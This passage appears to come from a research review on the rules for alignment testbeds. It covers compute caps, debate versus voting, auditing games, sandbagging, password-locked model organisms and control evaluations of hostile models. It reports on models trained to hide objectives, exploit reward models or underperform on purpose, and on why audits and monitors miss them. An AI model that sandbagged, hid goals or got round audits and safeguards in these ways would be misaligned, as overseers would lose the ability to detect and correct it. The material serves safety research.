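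The rules in this test also seem hard to reconcile with the results of the sycophancy experiment. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method. Under similar restrictions, the agents working on the small Qwen model closed at most 6 percent of the gap. The early Opus may have needed fewer examples because it is far more capable and had already seen alignment data. The two experiments were also scored differently, which may explain part of the contrast. Either way, the finding that the training method matters more than the data may hold only for small models.

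Sonnet 5 is also the kind of teacher that a strict ban would exclude. It is slightly less capable than the early Opus but has completed its own alignment training, so its answers might still be useful examples. The next experiment could compare the template-based recipe with one that trains Opus on Sonnet's replies, using a fresh audit that neither recipe was tuned on. If Sonnet's replies helped substantially, a ban on every outside teacher would rule out a method that frontier developers can already use.

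## How much computation a method may spend

A method that needs no outside teacher can still outperform its rivals by using more computation. It might train sixteen copies of a model and average them, or have one model answer each question a hundred times. Testbeds can cap three kinds of computation, and each cap represents a different limit in deployment.

| What the rule caps | The real limit | A method that spends a lot of it |
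|---|---|---|
| Training computation | The cost of hardware and the weeks it is busy | Training a chain of models, each on the last one's labels |
| Computation at the time of use | Delay and price for users | Sampling many answers and voting |
| Human time | The attention of the few people who can judge hard cases | Having experts read long debates |

It helps to count the computation used in training separately from the computation used to produce answers, because a developer trains a model once but runs it for every answer. Wen and colleagues report that one method from the April study of AI agents recovered 0.93 of the performance gap by training 16 copies of the student with different random seeds. To compare two chat replies, each copy reads them in both orders, so a single judgment takes 32 passes through a model. Another of the agents' methods recovered 0.78 with one ordinary pass.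 A developer who needs to score millions of replies might well choose the second method.

Human time is harder to price than computation. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, an AI agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. An hour of a researcher's time therefore cost as much as about 37 hours of an agent's, so a testbed that counts all resources in dollars will favor methods that replace people with computation. That is reasonable if a developer can hire more experts. But if only a dozen people can judge the work, a larger budget won't buy more of their time, and the testbed should cap expert hours separately.

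### Retraining from scratch

Without a cap on training, some testbeds give misleading results. Suppose a developer has trained a model in the usual way and suspects that it hides some harmful behavior. To look for a remedy, a team plants a known flaw in a copy of the model and checks which methods remove it. Erasing the copy's weights and repeating the usual training from the beginning is certain to remove the flaw, because planting it was never part of that training. But the usual training also produced the suspect model, so there is no reason to expect that repeating it would produce a better one.

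A training cap blocks this. If methods may spend at most 1 percent of the original training compute, they cannot retrain the model from scratch. The cap stands in for a rule that is harder to write down, that a method should not win merely by undoing the planting. It is not a forecast of the developer's budget, since a company that has trained a model once may be able to afford a second run.

Versions of the same trick that use less computation stay under the cap. A method could add a little random noise to the weights and then train briefly on the original mix of data. The noise may disrupt the planted flaw, and the brief training repairs the model's ordinary abilities without bringing the flaw back, because nothing in the original data teaches it. If the original data had caused the harmful behavior, the training could restore that behavior too. A method can also add noise unintentionally,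 because fine-tuning a model on examples it already handles perfectly still shifts its weights slightly at random.

Lowering the cap further would not solve the problem, because legitimate methods also need some training. Running noise plus brief retraining as a baseline with the same budget would be more useful. If the baseline removes the planted flaw as well as a more sophisticated method does, that method's success is poor evidence that it would work on a flaw produced by ordinary training.

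### Debate and voting at equal cost

Caps on computation at the time of use matter most for methods that query a model repeatedly. In *multi-agent debate*, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A majority vote then decides the result, rather than a weaker judge as in the debates discussed earlier. The obvious alternative to multi-agent debate is to sample many independent answers from one model and take the most common.

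*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared debate with voting on 23 open models. Three agents debated for three rounds, producing nine answers, so voting also used nine answers. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Task | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K math problems | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
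| MMLU exam questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

Debate seems clearly better than a single answer on three of the four tasks, but it only ties with nine votes on three tasks and loses on the fourth. Even the comparison with voting gives debate an advantage in computation, because agents have to reread each other's answers in every round. Debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens as voting and took 1.6 times as long.

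Much of that computation did not improve accuracy. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent after the first exchange of answers and then stayed flat through five rounds. An unintended limit also distorted the early results, because long debates exceeded the amount of text the models could take in, without any warning. Debate appeared to trail voting by 1.8 points, but after the researchers fixed the problem, the two scored the same.

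In *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025), debate used more computation than voting but scored lower on average. Voting used the first answers of five agents, while two rounds of debate brought the total to fifteen answers. Over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 76.9 percent with voting and 73.8 percent with the best form of debate. All of that lead came from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and debate 76. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4 percent and voting 73.2. With Llama 3.1 8B, voting led by about two points even without arithmetic.

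Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which debate leaves an agent's average chance of being right unchanged. Suppose an agent's belief amounts to three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so that it answers correctly 60 percent of the time. It then hears from a peer with the same belief and adds one count for whatever the peer answered. Its chance of being right becomes 4/6 if the peer was right and 3/6 if not:

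0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6

Voting, by contrast, amplifies a small lead, because the most probable answer becomes more likely to win as the number of votes grows. The model's weakness is that its agents only count answers. An agent that could tell a good argument from a bad one would learn more from a peer who was right, which is the purpose of debate. Ferreira and colleagues found that debates changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

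In other comparisons, debate mostly does worse than the alternative or about equally well. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) found in *The Cost of Consensus* that, for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as letting each agent revise its own answer alone, with equal or lower accuracy. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses canceling out.

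The clearest exception is *MADIAVE* (2025), in which GPT-4o inferred product attributes that were only implied. With ten calls to the model, a debate between two agents over five rounds scored 87.91 percent, and voting scored 86.69. A debate among five agents over two rounds, also ten calls, scored 86.15 percent, so whether debate beat voting depended on how the calls were divided between agents and rounds.

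### The size of the budget

When methods get equal budgets, the size of the budget can also change their ranking. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) capped the number of tokens models could use for reasoning before they answered. A single agent got the whole budget, while agents in a debate shared it. The questions required combining several facts. The table averages accuracy over four models and two datasets.

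| Reasoning tokens allowed | One agent (%) | Debate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 40.3 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.0 |

Debate's large lead at 100 tokens is suspect. Most of the lead came from Google's Gemini models, whose service follows the requested token limit only loosely. Designs that make several model calls also produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal budget. Experimenters therefore need to measure how much computation each method actually used.

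The single agent's advantage also depended on clean input. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the context with random tokens, agents working in sequence did better than a single agent.

All these studies measure whether debate produces more correct answers when every agent is trying to be right. They don't test whether it helps an overseer whose model may be misleading. If a model gives the same misleading answer every time, voting will select that answer. A testbed for that use still needs a similar control, in which the judge works alone with as much computation as the debate would use.

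### A method that wins per solution and loses per unit of computation

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to choose an answer from many solutions. One takes a majority vote. The other uses a *generative verifier*, a model that writes out a check of a solution before judging it. The verifier checks every solution 32 times, and the solution with the best average score is chosen. On competition math with Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier matched voting with a quarter as many solutions, so it looks much more efficient if one counts only solutions.

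The researchers measure the full cost as follows:

cost = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution, which was 2 here. Voting over 16 solutions takes 16 units of computation. Verifying four solutions with 32 checks each takes 4 × (1 + 64), or 260 units, about 16 times as much. Singhi and colleagues found that, across the numbers of solutions and checks they tried, the verifier needed up to 8 times as much computation as voting to reach the same accuracy.

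At high budgets the verifier overtakes voting, because voting stops improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8 percent, using 128 times the computation. The test had 128 problems, so the gain is about five problems at most. Nobody would use that much computation for ordinary chatbot replies, but a developer might for a rare decision with serious consequences, such as whether to run a suspicious program.

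The formula leaves out the compute used to train the verifier. The verifier learned from checks that GPT-4o wrote with access to the reference solutions, so a testbed that bans stronger teachers would exclude it no matter how little compute it needs to run.

### Bootstrapping and the cost of extra training

Bootstrapping, in which each model supervises a slightly larger one, takes more training computation. Burns and colleagues used two intermediate models, so they ran three rounds of weak-to-strong training instead of one.

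Replacing one large jump in model size with several small steps helped on chess puzzles. Plain fine-tuning on those puzzles recovered much of the performance gap when the student was only a little larger than its supervisor, but very little when it was far larger. With the smaller steps, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student. The method helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modeling. This does not surprise Burns and colleagues, because plain fine-tuning on those tasks did no worse across large differences in size than across small ones, so smaller steps had little to improve.

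The extra compute depends on how much more each model needs for training than the one before. If each needs ten times as much, the two intermediate rounds add 11 percent to the compute for the last round. If each needs only twice as much, they add 75 percent. A cap set at exactly one training run of the largest model would exclude bootstrapping in both cases, although an 11 percent increase would matter little to a developer.

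Requiring every method to use the same amount of computation isn't always fair either. If plain fine-tuning used bootstrapping's extra computation to train for longer, the student would start to learn more of its supervisor's mistakes. A budget works better as an upper limit, with each method free to stop earlier.

### What small models and tight caps can hide

Tight compute caps and small models make experiments less expensive, but they can eliminate methods that only work at scale. Burns and colleagues' confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning with small students, but roughly tripled the share of the gap recovered with the largest student and the weakest supervisor. A team that could test only small students would probably have dropped it. In the April study, ideas based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed. Wen and colleagues attribute this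 to the limited abilities of their small models, and they expect that ideas from large models can also fail on small ones.

Rankings can change even between models of fairly similar size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K math problems with several methods, using the same code for all of them. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model to favor good answers over bad ones more strongly than a frozen copy of itself does. SimPO is a variant that drops the copy and adjusts for answer length.

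| Training method | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |

SimPO was the worst of these three methods at every size up to 3 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. But the scores depend heavily on whether the model writes its answer in the expected format, which is why the 3-billion model appears worse than smaller ones. If answers were read more leniently, the 7-billion model would score about 81 percent after SimPO and 80 percent after supervised fine-tuning, which removes nearly all of SimPO's lead over fine-tuning. Li also trained only a small set of added weights at 7 billion parameters, although the same change made little difference at 3 billion. The study shows that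 the ranking of methods can reverse as models grow, but it is weaker evidence that the larger model reasons better after SimPO.

### Predicting which methods will scale

Developers may be able to spot such reversals without running every method at full size. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how reinforcement learning improves with computation. They fitted each method's results to a curve:

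R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R(C) is the share of attempts that succeed after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the starting value and A is the ceiling the method approaches. C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Which of two methods performs better can depend on the compute budget, as a made-up example shows. Both methods start at 0.2, with B equal to 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.5 and makes half its gain by 1,000 GPU-hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.6 but takes 4,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 0.35 to 0.28 at 1,000 GPU-hours, but the second leads by 0.52 to 0.48 at 16,000. Khatri and colleagues found that some real methods also looked better at small budgets and worse at large ones.

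For stable methods, the early part of a run predicted the rest well. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the largest run closely matched its results up to 100,000. The fits usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when results did not yet follow the curve. The agents in the August study of alignment failures had half a GPU-hour per method. The tasks and models differ too much for the 1,500-hour figure to apply to that study, but very short runs may end before there is any curve to fit. Each fit covers only one model, so it can't predict what happens when a developer moves to a larger one. Fitting a curve also requires known correct answers, so for tasks nobody can grade, developers would have to fit it on other tasks and hope it transfers.

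There is little direct evidence on whether rankings of alignment methods hold as models grow. In the August study, the selected methods still helped on larger models, but the researchers tried only one method per failure at the larger size, so it is unclear whether the same method would have come first. A recipe that needs little computation can work on a very capable model, as Anthropic's small training set did on an early Claude Opus 4.8. But finding that recipe took dozens of attempts, so finding a method can take far more computation than applying it.

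The August paper also warns that some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so researchers would need many long runs just to observe them. For failures that show up in small models, a team that has enough compute for a few large runs should reserve some of them for methods whose advantage grows with model size, even if those methods trail at the start. The confidence loss would have qualified, because its results improved relative to plain fine-tuning as the gap between student and supervisor widened.

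## Rules for testbeds with a planted problem or a hostile model

Some failures are hard to study because the model may conceal them. It might pursue a hidden goal, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities (*sandbagging*). Confirmed cases are rare, and when developers suspect a new one, nobody can tell them whether they are right. Researchers therefore train a flaw into a model, often called a *model organism*. Because they planted the flaw, they know what investigators ought to find.

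In these testbeds, the ground truth withheld from investigators is the flaw. The main rules set whether investigators may examine only the model's replies or also its weights, its training data and the version from before the flaw was added. Other rules cover what the experimenters tell investigators, such as whether the model has a flaw.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the automatic graders used in training, and to conceal this. In an exercise called an *auditing game*, four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three of the four found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. Those three had the model's weights and training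 data, while the fourth could only send it messages.

This suggests that access matters, but one team's result is weak evidence. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, that team would be the one with the least access one time in four. Comparing techniques on the same model gives better evidence. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) report that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions, but sparse autoencoders could help recover it. These tools break a model's internal features into parts that people can interpret, so they require the weights.

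Access to the training data may have helped because Marks and colleagues planted the objective partly with invented documents that described the behavior, so a team searching the data could read about the flaw. This advantage is less realistic, since the data might contain no such description if a flaw grew out of ordinary training.

### Who has which access

| What investigators can examine | Who normally has it |
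|---|---|
| The model's replies | Regulators, incident-response teams and most outside evaluators |
| Usage logs, hidden instructions and records of tool use | A company that runs another developer's model in its own product |
| Weights and internal features | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Training data and earlier versions | The developer, and rarely anyone else |

The table largely follows *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after something has gone wrong. Audits before an incident follow a similar pattern. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) reports that outside auditors often have only the model's replies and get anything more at the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) points out that safeguards on a released product may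 hide what the model can do, and that query caps may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

A replies-only rule therefore suits a testbed for regulators but is too strict for developers, who have the weights and should use them. A technique that wins with full access may be very useful to a developer, but a regulator can't use it unless the developer agrees to give more access.

### What the investigators know

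A game led by the UK's AI Security Institute had unusually detailed rules (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models, two that hid their full ability on at least one test and three that were harmless. A second team had to work out which were which.

| Rule for the investigating team | What it represents |
|---|---|
| No access to the models from which the five were made | An outside tester has no untouched copy for comparison |
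| No comparisons among the five | A tester usually has one suspect model |
| One weaker model, known to be harmless, for comparison | Testers can often consult an older model they trust |
| No training at first, then up to 16 correct demonstrations | Some testers can't train the model, and others can write only a few examples |
| 160 hours of work, then another 80 | Real tests have deadlines |

The experimenters also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives. Otherwise, the investigators could have won by noticing that someone had fine-tuned a model, without finding out what the fine-tuning did.

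In the first phase, the investigators classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than coin flips would get on average. They suspected all three harmless models, and the one model they considered fit to deploy was a sandbagger. Once they could train the models, they got two right. In later analysis, a single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbaggers. The investigators had run out of time to try this on the one task where the second sandbagger underperformed, so the deadline partly explains the poor result.

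Training on a demonstration sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. A developer who only wants the model's best work can use this training without knowing whether the model was holding back. The game included harmless models because a regulator deciding whether a company has a deceptive model needs to avoid false accusations.

AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted flaws, has more lenient rules. An AI agent investigates one model at a time, knowing that each has a planted behavior. It submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right. If developers received ten guesses about every model they built, they would have to check them all, and for a model without a flaw all ten would be wrong.

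Whether an audit finds anything can also depend on the hints auditors get. Lamerton and Roger tested models that secretly favored one politician, and fixed sets of test prompts detected nothing until the auditors knew which politician. Even then, no technique exposed the flaw in more than 17 percent of attempts. Searching the training data did flag planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

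### Traces that planting leaves behind

Planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise during ordinary training. The clearest evidence comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran each model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, before and after someone had fine-tuned it for a narrow purpose. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the change in the model's internal features:

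δ = average of (features after − features before)

δ revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added δ to the model's features while it wrote, its output resembled the fine-tuning data. For example, one model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began writing about a "cozy cat coffee".

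An AI agent given these comparisons and allowed five questions per model identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of 33 models. The best agent without the comparisons did so for 39 percent, although it could ask fifty questions. With the comparisons but no questions, the agent identified the purpose for 82 percent.

Minder and colleagues think the cause is overfitting. All the fine-tuning examples shared one subject, so the model could reduce its training error by carrying that subject into everything. The kind of broad training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left few or no traces. Mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal, and no agent could then reliably identify the purpose of the fine-tuning, though some models also learned the planted facts less well.

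If a testbed gives investigators the earlier model, comparing the two versions may therefore beat other methods because the training that planted the problem was narrow. Banning the comparison would be too strict for developers, who keep earlier versions. But the flaws that worry them might develop gradually over months of varied training, leaving no clean earlier version and no single subject to detect. The testbed is more realistic when the concern is that someone slipped a small, uniform set of harmful examples into the data near the end of training. It is also realistic for an open model that a third party has fine-tuned, since the original is public.

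The method of planting affects other techniques too. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors with documents describing it or with conversations demonstrating it. They then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The table shows the average change in the agent's success rate when it also had tools for examining the model's internals.

| Planted with | Training against confession | Change in success (percentage points) |
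|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

A team that tested only the first kind of model would conclude that the internal tools help. The technique with the best overall score also benefited from how the flaws were planted. It uses a second model to write many varied openings, which the suspect model then continues as plain text. This raised the success rate from 35.5 to 58 percent, but most of the gain came from models whose flaws were planted with documents. Those models had learned about their flaw from plain text, so having them write more plain text was a good way to reveal it.

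Some models reveal their planted flaw without any investigation. In June 2026, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* reported on the smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models whose flaws were planted using documents. About 15 percent of their replies mentioned the fictional AI system or company from those documents. In a sample of these replies, 41 percent had no connection to the prompt, and about half of those also stated the hidden behavior as fact. So roughly 3 percent of all replies revealed the flaw in response to an unrelated prompt.

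Commenters disagreed about how serious this is. One of AuditBench's creators replied that the benchmark's main results came from the larger Llama versions. Another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviors were too noticeable to be a good test of audits. A third described a tool that ranks a model's replies by how much less likely they are under a trusted reference model. The tool reached an average detection rate of 0.73 on AuditBench, the best so far, and nearly solved the models whose behaviors were planted with documents. This commenter warned that future deceptive models would not leak their hidden behaviors in this way, so researchers could misjudge how effective such tools are.

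In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built more models to study this problem and also concluded that the training method strongly affects how well interpretability tools work. A testbed should therefore plant the same flaw in several ways and report the results for each separately, because a technique that works on only one kind of planted model may be detecting side effects of the planting method rather than the flaw itself.

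### Hidden abilities and the supply of good examples

The rules about labels matter again when the planted problem is a hidden ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The experimenters can use the password to confirm that the ability is still there, but the method under test has to bring it out without the password.

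Greenblatt and colleagues varied the help that methods received:

| What the method gets | Situation it represents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A few high-quality demonstrations | Experts can do the task themselves | Fine-tuning recovers most of the hidden ability |
| Any number of demonstrations from a weaker model | Overseers do the task poorly | Fine-tuning beats the weaker model but often falls well short of the hidden ability |
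| Right-or-wrong verdicts, with a model whose visible attempts are fairly good | Overseers can check answers but not produce them | Reinforcement learning recovers most of the ability |
| The same verdicts, with a model whose visible attempts are very poor | Overseers can check answers, but there are almost no good ones to reward | Reinforcement learning is slow or fails |

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good demonstration was often enough to bring out the hidden ability. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a single letter conveys much less than a worked solution. A testbed that supplied expert demonstrations would make fine-tuning look like a nearly complete solution, but developers won't have such demonstrations if the hidden ability exceeds what people can do. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that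 Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A model trained that way may still be capable of more than it shows.

The choice of demonstrations also matters. When the researchers had locked a model on all of mathematics, demonstrations from one area unlocked the others, but demonstrations from a subject they had not locked helped little. Taylor and colleagues found that demonstrations of tasks where a model was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on tasks where it was. A rule that allows examples only from safe, checkable subjects is therefore much harder than one that allows a single example from the target task, and it is more realistic if nobody can do that task.

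Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for some other reason, because the researchers trained the strong behavior into them directly, which probably made it more salient. In a toy experiment, models locked from the beginning of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards, though the number was still small.

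### Making the planted model harder

Later work has reduced the need for good demonstrations. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ryd and colleagues recovered almost all of the hidden performance using only a weaker model, which first supplied demonstrations and then served as the grader in reinforcement learning. Finke and colleagues suspected that such methods succeeded partly because nobody had built the planted models to resist them.

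Their testbed uses models that look for security flaws in code. The planted model reports the flaws a weaker overseer could find alone and withholds the harder ones. The table shows the percentage of hard flaws that three models reported when simply asked, and again after two training steps on the weaker overseer's answers.

| Model | Simply asked | After two training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked | 0.7 | 61.4 |
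| Built to resist | 0 | 7.8 |
| Nothing to hide | 71.2 | 23.5 |

Two training steps nearly unlocked the password-locked model, so almost any training method would look good on it. The same amount of training did not unlock the resistant model, but slightly more did. The last row is for a model with no hidden ability, and it shows why such a test needs one. Training on the overseer's answers made this model much worse, presumably because it began to copy the overseer's mistakes. A low score after training can therefore mean that the method damaged the model, rather than that the model's ability is still hidden.

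One rule in this testbed is too strict for present developers. The investigators see the model's final answers but not its written reasoning, which often names the flaws the model leaves out of its answers. Anyone who could read that reasoning would catch the model withholding them. Finke and colleagues acknowledge this, but they designed the rule for future models, which they expect to be able to reason without writing it down. A method that fails under this rule may still be unnecessary today.

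A commenter on *three types of model organism* separates planted models meant as worst cases from those meant to resemble real ones. A worst-case model need not be realistic, because it is meant to set an upper limit on how hard the problem could be. A method that succeeds on it will probably work on easier cases too, and a method that fails may still work on the real case. The resistant model is closer to a worst case, although its creators acknowledge that stronger methods may defeat it.

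### Asking who the opponent is

Researchers in machine learning security had a similar debate years earlier. They were trying to protect image classifiers from people who alter an image to cause a mistake. Under the standard rules, the attacker received a random image x with the correct label y and looked for the change δ that increased the classifier's error L the most, while keeping the change small:

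maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ < ε

The limit ε was supposed to keep the change hard for people to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that well over fifty papers used rules like these, often citing security as the reason. They looked for a real system whose attackers would need to make undetectable changes, and found none. The usual example was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car would misread, but someone who wanted to cause a crash could knock the sign over instead.

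The mismatch affected which defenses looked good. Many defenses protected against small changes but made more mistakes on ordinary images, which helps an attacker who can submit any image. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the backgrounds of handwritten digits, the leading defense failed every time. Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, had helped introduce the small-change rule as an easy-to-score toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to other problems. The solutions mostly did not, but papers kept presenting the rule as a description of real attackers.

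Gilmer and colleagues asked researchers who cite security to name at least one real system that fits their rules. For a testbed with a planted problem, that means naming who or what would have caused the problem. The team that prepared the sandbagging models tried to fool the investigators, which fits the case of a dishonest developer facing an outside test well, but fits an accidental flaw less well because nobody would have worked to hide it. Taylor and colleagues think accidental sandbagging could be easier to detect if the model reasons openly about its strategy, or harder if the model adapts to the investigation.

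The 2018 paper also notes that an evaluation is incomplete if a defense appears to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker, because that attacker could have copied the weaker one. The same logic applies to AuditBench, where agents often did worse with additional tools that they could have ignored. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents followed false leads from some tools. These results measure how well one agent used the tools, so they are weak evidence that access to a model's internals has little value.

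### When the model is assumed to be hostile

A *control evaluation* tests whether a developer's safeguards would prevent serious harm if the model were working against them. The rules stipulate that the model is hostile, so investigators don't have to discover whether it is. Each of the three main rules represents a fact about deployment.

| Rule | Deployment fact |
|---|---|
| The model is hostile | Developers may be unable to rule this out for a very capable model |
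| The safeguards never learn the true outcome | Nobody can reliably label each action as harmful or harmless in time |
| Trusted review is limited | Expert time is scarce, and the models that developers trust are less capable |

The test would be trivial if the safeguards could consult the true outcomes. A testbed should also limit human review, because checking everything by hand would make almost any system safe but almost useless. The limit should be the amount of review a developer could sustain for months, and reviews of false alarms should count toward it.

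The result is a cautious estimate rather than a forecast, because it describes only one of two possibilities:

P(harm) = P(hostile) × P(harm if hostile) + P(not hostile) × P(harm if not hostile)

A control evaluation estimates the chance that a model would cause harm if it were hostile. If that chance is 5 percent and developers believe there is a 10 percent chance that their model is hostile, hostility adds half a percentage point to the overall risk. The evaluation can't estimate how likely the model is to be hostile, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes, which task sandwiching is better suited to study.

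The estimate is cautious only if the stand-in for the hostile model is at least as capable as the real one would be. If the stand-in is a person or a weaker model and misses opportunities that a future model would notice, the safeguards will look stronger than they are. Developers would therefore need to repeat the evaluation as models improve.

Safeguards that retrain the model are harder to test with control evaluations. Training might remove hostility that the experimenters planted but not hostility that arises naturally, as would happen if the model were retrained from scratch. Control evaluations are therefore most reliable for safeguards that don't change the weights, such as monitoring and review. Methods meant to change a model's goals need other evidence, and a poor control result is not a reason to reject them.
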